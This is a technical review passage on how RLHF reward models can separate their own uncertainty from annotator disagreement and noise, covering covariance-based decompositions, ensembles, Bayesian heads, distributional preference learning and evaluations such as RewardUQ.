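The paper tests its rule only on synthetic data generated from the model that its theorems assume. The researchers simulated cases that called for each of the three treatments and gave them matching anonymous labels. With those labels alone, the rule performed near chance. Adding repeats let it identify the cases for personalising, adding abstentions let it identify those for further questions, and it needed both to identify all three. The simulations used between 2 and 64 repeats per case. Even with 64, the rule would wrongly recommend personalising for roughly 15% of evenly split cases that only need denoising, according to the normal approximation. The simulations confirm the algebra, but they cannot show whether real annotators' repeat answers are independent.

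At these prices, developers have to pool repeat labels from many pairs. They can still compare disagreement rates if both rates come from annotators who judged the same pairs. The average gap between the rates then equals half the average $\tau$.

Pooling labels from different pairs can overstate disagreement if we treat them as labels for a single pair. Suppose everyone prefers the first response in half the pairs and the second response in the other half. The pooled labels average 0, and every annotator gives the same answer when shown a pair again, so the covariance formula would give a $\tau$ of 1 even though nobody disagrees. The variance comes from differences between the pairs. Similarly, a reward model that can't tell those pairs apart is uncertain because it lacks information about how they differ, even though the annotators agree.

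### Measuring ignorance with two annotators

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) measures model uncertainty by training a model to predict two people's answers to the same question. Seeing one person's answer should improve the model's prediction of the other's only if the model hasn't learned how people in general answer that question, just as cheating from a neighbour's paper helps only a student who doesn't already know the answer.

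The paper's simplest example is a coin. If a model has learned that a coin is fair, it should predict heads with probability 0.5, and seeing one flip should not change its prediction for the next. Now suppose that half the coins come up heads 90% of the time, the other half 10% of the time, and the model can't distinguish them. It should again predict 0.5, but after one head, the coin is probably one that favours heads, so the prediction for the next flip should rise to 0.82. The paper's measure of ignorance multiplies the original prediction of 0.5 by the increase of 0.32, giving 0.16. This is the square of 0.4, the distance from the prediction of 0.5 to either kind of coin's true probability of heads.

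The general result requires calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Let $G$ be a group of inputs that the model can't tell apart, and let $p(X)$ be the true probability of a positive answer for an input $X$ in the group. Two people's answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ to the same input are independent, so both are positive with probability $p(X)^2$. Averaging over the group and subtracting the square of the mean gives

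$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2 \mid G) = \mathrm{Var}(p(X) \mid G).$$

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model must predict the covariance between two answers correctly if it is calibrated at predicting them together. For preference labels, $p(X)$ is the share of annotators who prefer the first response. The model should predict a covariance of 0 whether it knows that annotators are evenly split on a pair of responses or knows that they all answer at random. The method therefore separates the model's ignorance from variation in the labels, but it does not separate persistent disagreement from noise.

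A well-calibrated reward model can still be wrong about individual pairs of responses. A model that outputs 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated if half the labels favour the first response. With two independent labels per pair, we can measure the error of any reward model, including one trained in the ordinary way. Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response, $\hat p$ the model's prediction of it, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ the two labels, each 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The product $(Y_1 - \hat p)(Y_2 - \hat p)$ then averages $(p - \hat p)^2$, the squared error of the prediction. For the model that always outputs 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the two annotators agree and $-0.25$ when they don't. If they agree on 70% of pairs, the average is 0.10, so the model's root-mean-square error is about 0.32. Johnson and colleagues use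 the same product to correct a model's confidence intervals when it isn't well calibrated.

Their main test used CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 10,000 small images, each labeled by more than 50 people. This let the researchers compare a model's estimated error with its actual error, measured against the share of people who chose each category. Their best model estimated an average squared error of 0.054, and the actual value was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. The researchers then made the task harder by adding categories and scrambling the middle of each image. The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 while its actual error rose to 0.148. The new method estimated 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150.

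The ensemble failed because its members made similar mistakes, the same problem described earlier with reward models that all default to 0.5. However, the test used pictures of trucks and deer, and recognising those may be easier than predicting how a population will judge a poem. The new method also sometimes produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers had to add a penalty to discourage them.

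### From variance to the entropy of an ensemble

The entropy decomposition for ensembles gives the right aleatoric uncertainty only if the members' probabilities resemble the true ones. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes this requirement precise for models that output a distribution of probabilities, such as an ensemble, in which each member supplies one probability. Such a model is higher-order calibrated if, across all the inputs that receive a given distribution, the true probabilities have that same distribution.

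Suppose half the members of an ensemble output 0.95 for a pair of responses and half output 0.05. Higher-order calibration requires that, among all pairs with this output, 95% of annotators prefer the first response for half the pairs and 5% do for the other half. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the members' mean entropy then equals the true average entropy of the labels for these pairs. The rest of the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction measures how much the true probabilities vary among the pairs. The proof makes no assumptions about the data, but it guarantees only the average over these pairs, not the value for each one.

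Like Johnson and colleagues, they show that one label per input can't reveal whether a model meets this standard. Two labels are enough to measure aleatoric uncertainty as $4p(1-p)$, which is proportional to the variance of a label, but measuring it as entropy takes more. For example, suppose the share of people preferring the first response is 0.1 for half the pairs in one group and 0.9 for the other half. In a second group, the share is 0.5 for 36% of pairs, 0 for 32%, and 1 for 32%. The shares in both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, but the average entropy of the labels is 0.47 bits in the first group and 0.36 bits in the second. Telling the groups apart would take at least four labels per pair.

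Ahdritz and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10H agree with the theory. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, measured as entropy, became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two gave a significant gain. Variance is a safer measure than entropy for a developer with only two or three labels per pair.

### Separating all three sources

Labels from two different annotators separate the model's ignorance from everything else, and repeated labels from the same annotator separate persistent disagreement from noise. None of these papers combines the two results. This report derives the combined split from the law of total variance. It is not a published theorem, although it has the same three terms as Lail's sum.

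Let $X$ be a random pair of responses from a group $G$ that the reward model can't tell apart, and $Z$ a random annotator. Code the label $Y$ as 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. Write $q(X,Z)$ for the probability that annotator $Z$ chooses the first response, and $p(X)$ for its average over annotators. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid G) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p(X) \mid G)}_{\text{ignorance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(q(X,Z) \mid X) \mid G\big]}_{\text{persistent disagreement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[q(X,Z)(1 - q(X,Z)) \mid G\big]}_{\text{noise}}.$$

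Labels from two different annotators on the same pair share only $X$, so their covariance equals ignorance. Two labels from the same annotator on that pair share both $X$ and $Z$, so their covariance equals ignorance plus persistent disagreement. Subtracting the first covariance from the second leaves persistent disagreement, and subtracting the second from the total variance leaves noise.

Suppose the total variance is 0.25, the covariance between annotators is 0.05, and the covariance between repeated labels from the same annotator is 0.17. Ignorance is then 0.05, persistent disagreement is $0.17 - 0.05 = 0.12$, and noise is $0.25 - 0.17 = 0.08$. The developer would see labels split evenly overall, with different annotators disagreeing 40% of the time and annotators contradicting themselves 16% of the time. Noise is half the rate of self-contradiction, and persistent disagreement is half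 the difference between the two rates.

Pooling makes these estimates practical. If the developer measured each rate on 1,000 separate pairs from the group, the standard error of the estimate of persistent disagreement would be about 0.01. However, 0.12 is an average over the group. Some pairs may divide people firmly while others cause no lasting disagreement, and the developer would need a reward model that can tell them apart.

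The split also requires labels to be independent once the pair and the annotator are fixed. If fatigue pushes everyone who labels certain pairs towards the shorter response, the extra agreement will inflate the estimate of ignorance. If annotators remember their earlier answers, this will inflate the estimate of persistent disagreement instead. The annotators who give repeat labels must also resemble the rest, and they may not if only the most diligent return for another session.

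If the reward model predicts the covariances itself, it has to be calibrated both for labels from two annotators and for labels from one annotator answering twice. The developer can check this on labels held back from training.

Finally, the data distribution must not shift. The guarantees of Johnson and colleagues hold if a developer selects pairs by the model's output, but not if the selection uses something the model ignores. If a reward model can't distinguish medical questions from small talk, covariances measured on a mixture of the two may be badly wrong for a medical chatbot. Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem, because it changes the responses that the reward model scores. The new responses may be unlike any that annotators labeled, and the estimate of model uncertainty would be least reliable on those responses, where the developer needs it most.

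Even with perfect data, whether uncertainty counts as model uncertainty or human disagreement depends on the reward model's inputs. If annotators are firmly split over blunt responses and the model has no information about who is judging, the split is persistent disagreement. If the model also receives the annotator's identity, it can learn who likes bluntness, and whatever it has not yet learned about that person counts as model uncertainty.

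### What a single score learns from mixed annotators

Most reward models output a single score per response and do not take the annotator's identity as input. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out what that score means when annotators want different things. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here equals a response's average probability of being preferred to the other responses.

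The theorem follows from the training loss. At the minimum, each response's average predicted probability of winning equals its actual average probability. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores put the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all responses, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. The loss also includes a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.

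Giving each response a single score can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, or 70% overall. B therefore gets the highest score, although most annotators think A is the best response. The fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts that an annotator will prefer B to A with probability 0.58, but the true figure is 0.40. Pairwise labels identify the average preference for each pair, but a model with one score per response can still misrepresent it.

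The same example shows why annotators might misreport their preferences. If the people who prefer A said they liked B least, they would lower B's average to 40%, and A would get the highest score.

The score also doesn't measure average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but for a minority the information is very valuable. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 point from an answer without it, and 20% gain 10 points from an answer with it. The average benefit is 0.8 points without the information and 2 points with it. If the minority gained only 2 points, the average with the information would be 0.4, so leaving it out would give the higher average. In both cases, 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues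 prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. Repeat labels wouldn't help, because they would show that the minority's preference is consistent but not how much the minority gains.

A single score ranks responses by average benefit if the deviations from that average caused by hidden context are independent across responses and follow the same distribution, with some mild conditions on its shape. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution condition because opinions vary much more about one response than about the other.

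### When the hidden types stay hidden

Besides the size of the disagreement, a developer who wants to personalise responses needs to know which preferences go together, so that they can recognise groups of like-minded people. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies this problem. According to Saravanan and colleagues, it shows that comparisons between two responses are not enough to identify the hidden preferences in this setting, but richer feedback, such as rankings, can be enough.

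This can happen when each annotator compares only one pair. For example, in one population, half the annotators rank three responses A > B > C and the other half rank them C > B > A. In another population, half rank them B > A > C and the other half C > A > B. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations. Repeat labels on the same pair wouldn't distinguish the populations either, because every annotator is consistent and $\tau$ is 1 for all three pairs.

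The difference matters to a developer who can offer only one response. B is a reasonable compromise in the first population, where it is everyone's second choice, but half the annotators in the second population like it least. Asking each annotator to choose the best of all three responses would distinguish the populations, since nobody in the first would choose B and half of the second would. Keeping annotator identifiers and asking each person about two different pairs would also work, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population but prefers C to B in the second.

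## Experiments on model ignorance: ensembles and Bayesian reward models

To measure a reward model's error directly, researchers need pairs that at least two people have labeled. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so researchers usually estimate ignorance from the model instead. They vary the training and see how much the scores change, or they calculate how tightly the labels constrain the model's weights. Neither approach guarantees that the estimate will be large where the model is wrong.

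### How ensembles and dropout produce a spread

The most compute-intensive kind of ensemble repeats the fine-tuning for every member. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, made several copies of one pre-trained language model, gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tuned all of its layers on preference labels. For each copy, they also gave every comparison an even chance of counting double or not at all. This form of bootstrapping imitates the effect of having collected a different sample of labels. They estimated epistemic uncertainty for a pair as the variance of the copies' predicted probabilities.

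An ensemble takes less compute if its members share most of the network. A language model turns a prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers from which the final layer calculates the score. Researchers can freeze the language model and train several small networks, called heads, on the same embeddings. *RewardUQ* trains 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units, and uses the mean of their outputs as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. An optional penalty keeps each head near its random starting weights so that the heads don't all become alike.

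Adapters are a compromise between separate heads and full copies of the model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the calculation in the layers of a frozen language model. *RewardUQ* trains eight LoRA adapters, so each ensemble member produces its own embeddings, whereas heads on a shared model all use the same ones.

Dropout requires only one trained model. *RewardUQ* uses it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. A response's implicit reward depends on how much training raised or lowered its probability. At test time, a random mask sets some of the embedding's numbers to zero just before the last layer. Twenty masks give 20 rewards, whose standard deviation serves as the uncertainty estimate.

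### Why scores need a common zero

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the members of an ensemble can settle on different overall score levels. Suppose one member scores an encouraging comment on a poem at 2 and a blunt one at 1, while another scores them at 12 and 11. Both predict a 0.73 probability that an annotator will prefer the encouraging comment. The standard deviation of the encouraging comment's score is about 7, even though the members agree completely about the preference.

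*RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty proportional to the square of $r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)$, which centres the scores of each pair around zero. In the example, it would push both members towards scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the spread would disappear. The paper calls centring crucial and often overlooked. However, the best settings it found left the penalty off for three of the ten starting models on which it trained ensembles of heads, so the spreads of those three may include arbitrary offsets.

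Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the spread of the score gap or of the predicted probability, as Gleave and Irving did. Errors common to both responses also cancel out in the gap. *RewardUQ* instead calculates a range for each score and takes the largest and smallest gaps that the two ranges allow. If both scores are uncertain by 1 point but always err in the same direction by the same amount, the gap is certain, but this calculation still gives it a margin of 2 points either way.

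### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head estimates model uncertainty with a formula instead of an ensemble. The score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, $r = \theta^\top z$. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the prior precision. The labels then determine the most probable weights. The Laplace approximation models the remaining uncertainty as a normal distribution centred on those weights, with a width set by the curvature of the log-probability there. A sharper peak gives a narrower distribution, because fewer other weights fit the labels nearly as well.

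For comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the difference between the embeddings of the two responses and $\hat p_i$ the fitted probability of the observed preference. The curvature is

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top, \qquad w_i = \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i),$$

and the posterior standard deviation of the score gap for a new pair with embedding difference $d$ is

$$s(d) = \sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}.$$

With a single feature, a prior precision of 1, a feature difference of 1 in every comparison and a curvature weight of 0.25, $H$ is $1 + 0.25n$ after $n$ labels. The standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, after four labels and $1/\sqrt{26}$, or 0.20, after 100. If the weight is held at 0.25, these figures are the same whether or not the annotators agree, because reversing a label changes the sign of $d_i$, which has no effect on $d_i d_i^\top$.

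The weight is 0.25 only when the fitted probability is 0.5, which happens when the labels split evenly. If all 100 annotators choose the same response, the fitted probability rises to about 0.97 and the weight falls to 0.03, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.49 for the gap. Agreement therefore makes the size of the gap less certain, because a large gap and a very large one predict nearly the same labels. It also makes the predicted probability more certain, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points after 100 unanimous labels, compared with 4.9 after an even split.

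*RewardUQ* drops the curvature weights, which avoids recalculating the whole sum whenever the fitted weights change. Its standard deviation then depends only on which pairs annotators compared, not on their answers. In the example, it would be 0.45 after four labels and 0.10 after 100. To calculate the uncertainty of a single score, *RewardUQ* replaces $d$ with the response's embedding. A feature with the same value in every response then adds uncertainty that no comparison can reduce, which is another form of the centring problem.

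A Bayesian head correctly has low uncertainty after many evenly split labels, because it has learned that opinion is divided. But if the embedding leaves out something that matters, the head fails like a model that can't distinguish two kinds of biased coin. After hundreds of labels, it is nearly certain of a probability of 0.5, which is wrong in every case.

### What conflicting labels do to the spread

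A bootstrapped ensemble is sensitive to conflicting labels. If four annotators split two against two, and each member fits the labels it receives exactly, the members' predicted probabilities will have a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points. With 100 evenly split labels, this falls to about 5. If the annotators are unanimous, resampling changes nothing. The extra spread is a legitimate part of epistemic uncertainty, since four divided labels are weak evidence of how preferences split in the population. However, where data are scarce, it makes an ensemble look more uncertain about contested pairs than about uncontested ones.

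Without bootstrapping, every member learns from the same labels, so the spread comes from the starting weights and any randomness in training. Conflicting labels affect the spread only indirectly, by causing members to diverge during training.

With dropout, the spread in reward between masks need not shrink as data accumulate, and it can even grow. Suppose, in a case much simpler than a full language model, that the reward is one weight $\theta$ times a feature equal to 1, with a dropout rate of 10%. The mask removes the feature a tenth of the time and scales it up by $1/0.9$ otherwise, so the reward's standard deviation across masks is $\theta/3$. Evenly split labels keep $\theta$ near zero, so the spread is near zero after four labels as well as after 400. Consistent labels make $\theta$ larger and so increase the spread.

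| Method | Where the spread comes from | Effect of conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with bootstrapping | Starting weights and resampled labels | Increase it, mainly when labels are few |
| Ensemble on identical data | Starting weights and randomness in training | Indirect |
| Dropout | Random removal of features | Can reduce it |
| Bayesian head with curvature weights | Prior and labeled comparisons | Reduce it for the score gap, increase it for the probability |
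| Bayesian head without them | Prior and labeled comparisons | None |

### How much reward models differ after retraining

The best-known figures on retraining come from *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) and its expanded version, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025). The study compared the scores of ten reward models, trained on the same data with the same settings, on four test sets covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The variance of the ten scores for each accepted response ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in every test set. A variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 2-point gap between two responses would mean a preference probability of 0.88.

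Both papers report that Banerjee and Gopalan built the ten models by first training one reward model on roughly 50,000 preference pairs, starting from Gemma-2B-it, a language model with about two billion parameters. They then froze the language model, attached nine more linear heads and trained all ten heads together. Sharing the language model reduced storage from about 90 GB to 9.34 GB and left 20,480 weights to train. Yet both papers describe the ten models as independently trained, and Gopalan (2024), in a talk also titled *Towards Reliable Alignment*, said the training was completely independent. Unless the talk described an earlier experiment, the published figures measure variation between heads on one shared model.

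Some of the variation may also be an artefact. The papers don't describe centring the scores, so constant offsets between heads could account for much of the variance. Banerjee and colleagues checked whether the heads differ only by a constant, using the gap between the scores of the accepted and rejected responses. The gap also varied substantially, so offsets can't explain all of the variance, but the check doesn't show how much they do explain.

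The short training is another reason for doubt. The heads trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which with their optimiser moves each weight by roughly 0.02 at most. A common default for a layer of this size draws the starting weights at random between −0.022 and 0.022. If the added heads started that way, much of their disagreement could be left over from the random start. Longer training would tend to remove this leftover disagreement, because the loss for a linear head on fixed embeddings has no separate local minima where heads could get stuck. Retraining the whole language model would also change the embeddings and might produce more variation than the heads did.

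The 2025 paper adds a second source of variance, predicted disagreement among people. Banerjee and colleagues prompted language models to represent a diverse population and give a range of scores for a text's aesthetic value, with a wider range if people were likely to disagree strongly. They then put the variance of this range into the same training penalty as the variance of the ensemble. The penalty therefore mixes up disagreement with ignorance, because it treats a text that divides readers like one that the reward model has not learned to judge.

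### Whether the spread predicts errors

Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, using language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, but using the spread of their predictions to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random.

To find out why, they needed to know the true preference probability for each pair. They trained an "oracle" on the full set of human labels and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They then drew artificial labels from these probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and compared each ensemble's spread with its actual error. This design avoids the need for multiple human labels per pair, but the artificial annotators differ only by chance, so the experiment contains noise and no persistent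 disagreement.

The spread predicted error only weakly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and rose to 0.36 for an ensemble of 42, the best result in the study. Larger models did slightly better. Bootstrapping seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model, but they did not test this explanation. They propose pre-training several language models separately, which would be very expensive. They also suggest that thousands of members might be enough, which seems doubtful. With 42 members, the sampling error of a standard deviation is already only about 11%, so adding members would mostly make the estimate of the same spread more precise.

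A correlation of 0.36 is also weaker evidence against the ensemble than it seems, because even a perfect estimate of uncertainty gives only the typical size of an error. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, the ensemble gives the right standard deviation for every pair, and about two thirds of those standard deviations lie within a factor of 1.5 of the median. The rank correlation with the sizes of the actual errors would still be only about 0.4. If the model were equally uncertain about every pair, the correlation would be zero. A proper test would group pairs by spread and compare the average squared error in each group with the variance the ensemble predicts.

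Researchers still rely on these methods. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends ensembles and Bayesian final layers as practical ways to estimate uncertainty and penalise doubtful scores, but only if the variance tracks true epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving found that link to be weak.

### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* compares ensembles of heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters, dropout with DPO, and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers trained each on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000), and the data for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). They started from Qwen 3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen 3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. To limit computation, they compared adapters and dropout only on models of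 up to 4 billion parameters. The final tests all used RewardBench, a collection of pairs with one accepted and one rejected response.

A prediction is correct if the accepted response gets the higher score, and confident if the ranges of the two scores do not overlap. Let $W$ be the share of pairs that the model predicts correctly, $C_T$ the share it predicts correctly and confidently, and $C_F$ the share it predicts wrongly but confidently. The main measure is the ranking score

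$$RS = \frac{C_T}{W + 0.2(1-W)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-W) + 0.2W}.$$

*RewardUQ* also measures calibration in two ways. The first is the usual comparison of predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The second uses upper and lower bounds on each probability, and counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them.

No method had the best ranking score in every setting. The Bayesian head came first in most, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The paper names model size and the starting model as the most important factors, and its discussion emphasizes the starting model. Methods that keep the language model frozen improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model. With a general Qwen 3 model, adapters and dropout did better because they can adjust the embeddings. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the paper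 attributes to overconfidence.

Calibration differed less between methods. Calibration error was typically below 0.10 for the predictions and below 0.04 for the bounds. The main exception was the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, whose bounds became much less reliable.

The Skywork models have an advantage partly because they had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs, roughly 95 to 420 times as many as each of the three training sets contains. The practical advice to start from an existing reward model is still sound. But the Bayesian head's formula counts only the new comparisons, so its uncertainty doesn't reflect what the model learned from the earlier ones.

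A model can also get a higher ranking score if its ranges have zero width, meaning it expresses no uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident about 40 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20. Its score is $0.40/0.84 - 0.05/0.36$, or 0.34. With the same predictions and zero-width ranges, it would be confident about every pair and score $0.80/0.84 - 0.20/0.36$, or 0.40. The researchers partly guard against this by excluding poorly calibrated settings before ranking the rest. The ranges also differ in width by design. They extend 2 standard deviations either side of the score for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian head, which may account for some of the Bayesian head's lead.

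The calibration measures have the opposite weakness, since bounds of 0 and 1 on every probability would have no error but be useless. A low calibration error for the predictions is not conclusive either. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a related test, in which researchers correct a model's predictions and measure the improvement. A large improvement proves that the model was miscalibrated, but it may have been miscalibrated even if the improvement is small.

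The data are the main limitation for separating ignorance from disagreement. *RewardUQ* treats each comparison as a single binary label and describes no dataset with several human labels per pair. The preferences in UltraFeedback come from AI feedback. The experiments therefore cannot test *RewardUQ*'s assumption that all uncertainty about the reward is epistemic.

For example, suppose half of a model's wrong predictions are on unfamiliar prompts, where people agree but the model has learned too little. The other half are on familiar prompts that divide people, where the single test label comes from the minority. One method gives wide ranges only to the unfamiliar prompts, and another gives them only to the divisive ones. If both methods give wide ranges to the same number of correct predictions, they get the same ranking score, although only the first measures the model's ignorance.

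Researchers could tell these methods apart using a dataset with several annotators per pair, such as MultiPref. They could compare groups of pairs on which the model has the same average squared error but annotators disagree by different amounts. If an ensemble's spread were larger in the groups with more disagreement, the spread would be measuring disagreement as well as ignorance.

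## Experiments on predicting disagreement: reward models that output a distribution

Collecting more labels should shrink the spread of an ensemble but not the disagreement between annotators, so some researchers train reward models to predict that disagreement as part of the output. Some of these models give each response a distribution of scores, and others consist of several reward functions that can rank responses differently. What the predicted spread measures depends on the labels used to fit it.

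### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context, the influences on labels that aren't in the reward model's input. Given an encouraging comment on a poem, an ordinary reward model outputs one score, whereas a distributional reward model outputs the range of scores the comment would receive as the hidden context varies, for example from one annotator to another.

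The method has two versions. The mean-and-variance version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response and assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. It predicts a label as if it drew one score for each response independently and picked the higher. The probability that $A$ wins is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

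where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 0.76. If both standard deviations are 3, it falls to 0.59.

The categorical version outputs a probability for each score in a fixed, evenly spaced list. It adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which $A$ scores higher than $B$ and counts equal scores as half a win. Unlike a normal distribution, its output distribution can have two separate peaks, one for people who love a response and one for those who detest it.

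A model can learn the spread of a response's reward even from one label per pair, because the spread changes how often the response wins against weak and strong rivals. Suppose the rivals' rewards have means of −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1. A response with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 beats the weak rival 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3, the figures are 74% and 26%. Few responses in real datasets appear in many comparisons, so the model has to learn this pattern from similar responses.

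The pattern appears when annotators hold firm but opposing views, and also when they judge a response erratically. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count both causes as hidden context, along with preferences that change with the day of the week and instructions that differ between parts of a dataset. The method therefore detects any hidden influence on the labels, not only differences between people.

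They also say that the spread is not meant to represent uncertainty from limited data. However, a trained network may mix this uncertainty with human disagreement. It may give wide distributions to responses whose labels look split only because the network can't distinguish different kinds of prompt.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, the method uses a version of the explained variance from regression:

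$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across responses, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance within a response. An $r^2$ of 1 means the visible text accounts for all the variation in scores, and lower values mean hidden context accounts for more.

The first test used artificial data in which the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. An alternative below 0.8 had a score equal to the number itself. An alternative of 0.8 or more had a score of either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. The models correctly gave wide distributions to the alternatives above 0.8.

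### A test with two sets of instructions

The second test used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on each half and on the combined data, without including which instruction applied to each comparison. The $r^2$ was lowest for the combined data in both versions.

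| Training labels | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The absolute values are harder to interpret. On the same helpfulness labels, one version attributes 11% of the variance to hidden context and the other 37%. Developers can use the measure to compare datasets if they keep the version the same, but not to determine how much people disagree. In addition, the hidden context in this test was a difference in instructions, so a single annotator who followed both instructions perfectly could have produced the same conflict.

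The researchers also checked whether the spread was useful for individual responses. They took jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer, and paired a safe response with a harmful one for each. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases after training on helpfulness labels, 3.7% after training on harmlessness labels and 25.1% after training on both.

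Judged by their mean scores, the distributional models did worse than the standard model trained on the same combined data, at 30.5% for the mean-and-variance version and 32.1% for the categorical one. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of each distribution, which for a normal distribution is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, cut the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. For example, when a prompt asked for an article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, the harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, so its 1st percentile was lower.

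The distributional models were only slightly less accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The standard model trained on both sets of labels agreed with annotators on 68.2% of these comparisons, while the two distributional models agreed on 66.4% and 66.2% when responses were ranked by the 1st percentile. The spread of the predicted distribution was informative about responses on which the two instructions conflict. Testing whether a model can also predict when people disagree under the same instructions requires a dataset with several annotators per pair.

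### How ordinary reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which they had studied the causes of disagreement. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They called a pair agreed if no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and substantially contested if annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions.

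Ordinary reward models scored one response above the other by almost as much on contested pairs as on agreed ones. In one model, trained on aggregated labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.34 on substantially contested ones. The gap was still 0.86 when most annotators had called a tie. Zhang and colleagues report the same problem in Bradley-Terry models, including those trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

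A Bradley-Terry model should show some gap on contested pairs. If three of four annotators prefer one response, the model should give that response a probability of 0.75. The researchers also measured the gap in favour of whichever response the model preferred, so it could never be negative, and random errors in the scores would tend to increase it. Neither point explains why the gaps on contested and agreed pairs are so similar.

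A separate measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen contested pair above a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the ordinary models, the researchers treated a small score gap as the sign of disagreement. This gave an AUROC between 0.400 and 0.494 on MultiPref and between 0.481 and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing.

An AUROC below 0.5 means contested pairs tended to have larger gaps than agreed ones. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, had the lowest AUROC. Treating a large gap as the sign of disagreement would have raised it to 0.600. Responses that differ greatly in length or format may both divide annotators and receive very different scores, but the researchers did not test this.

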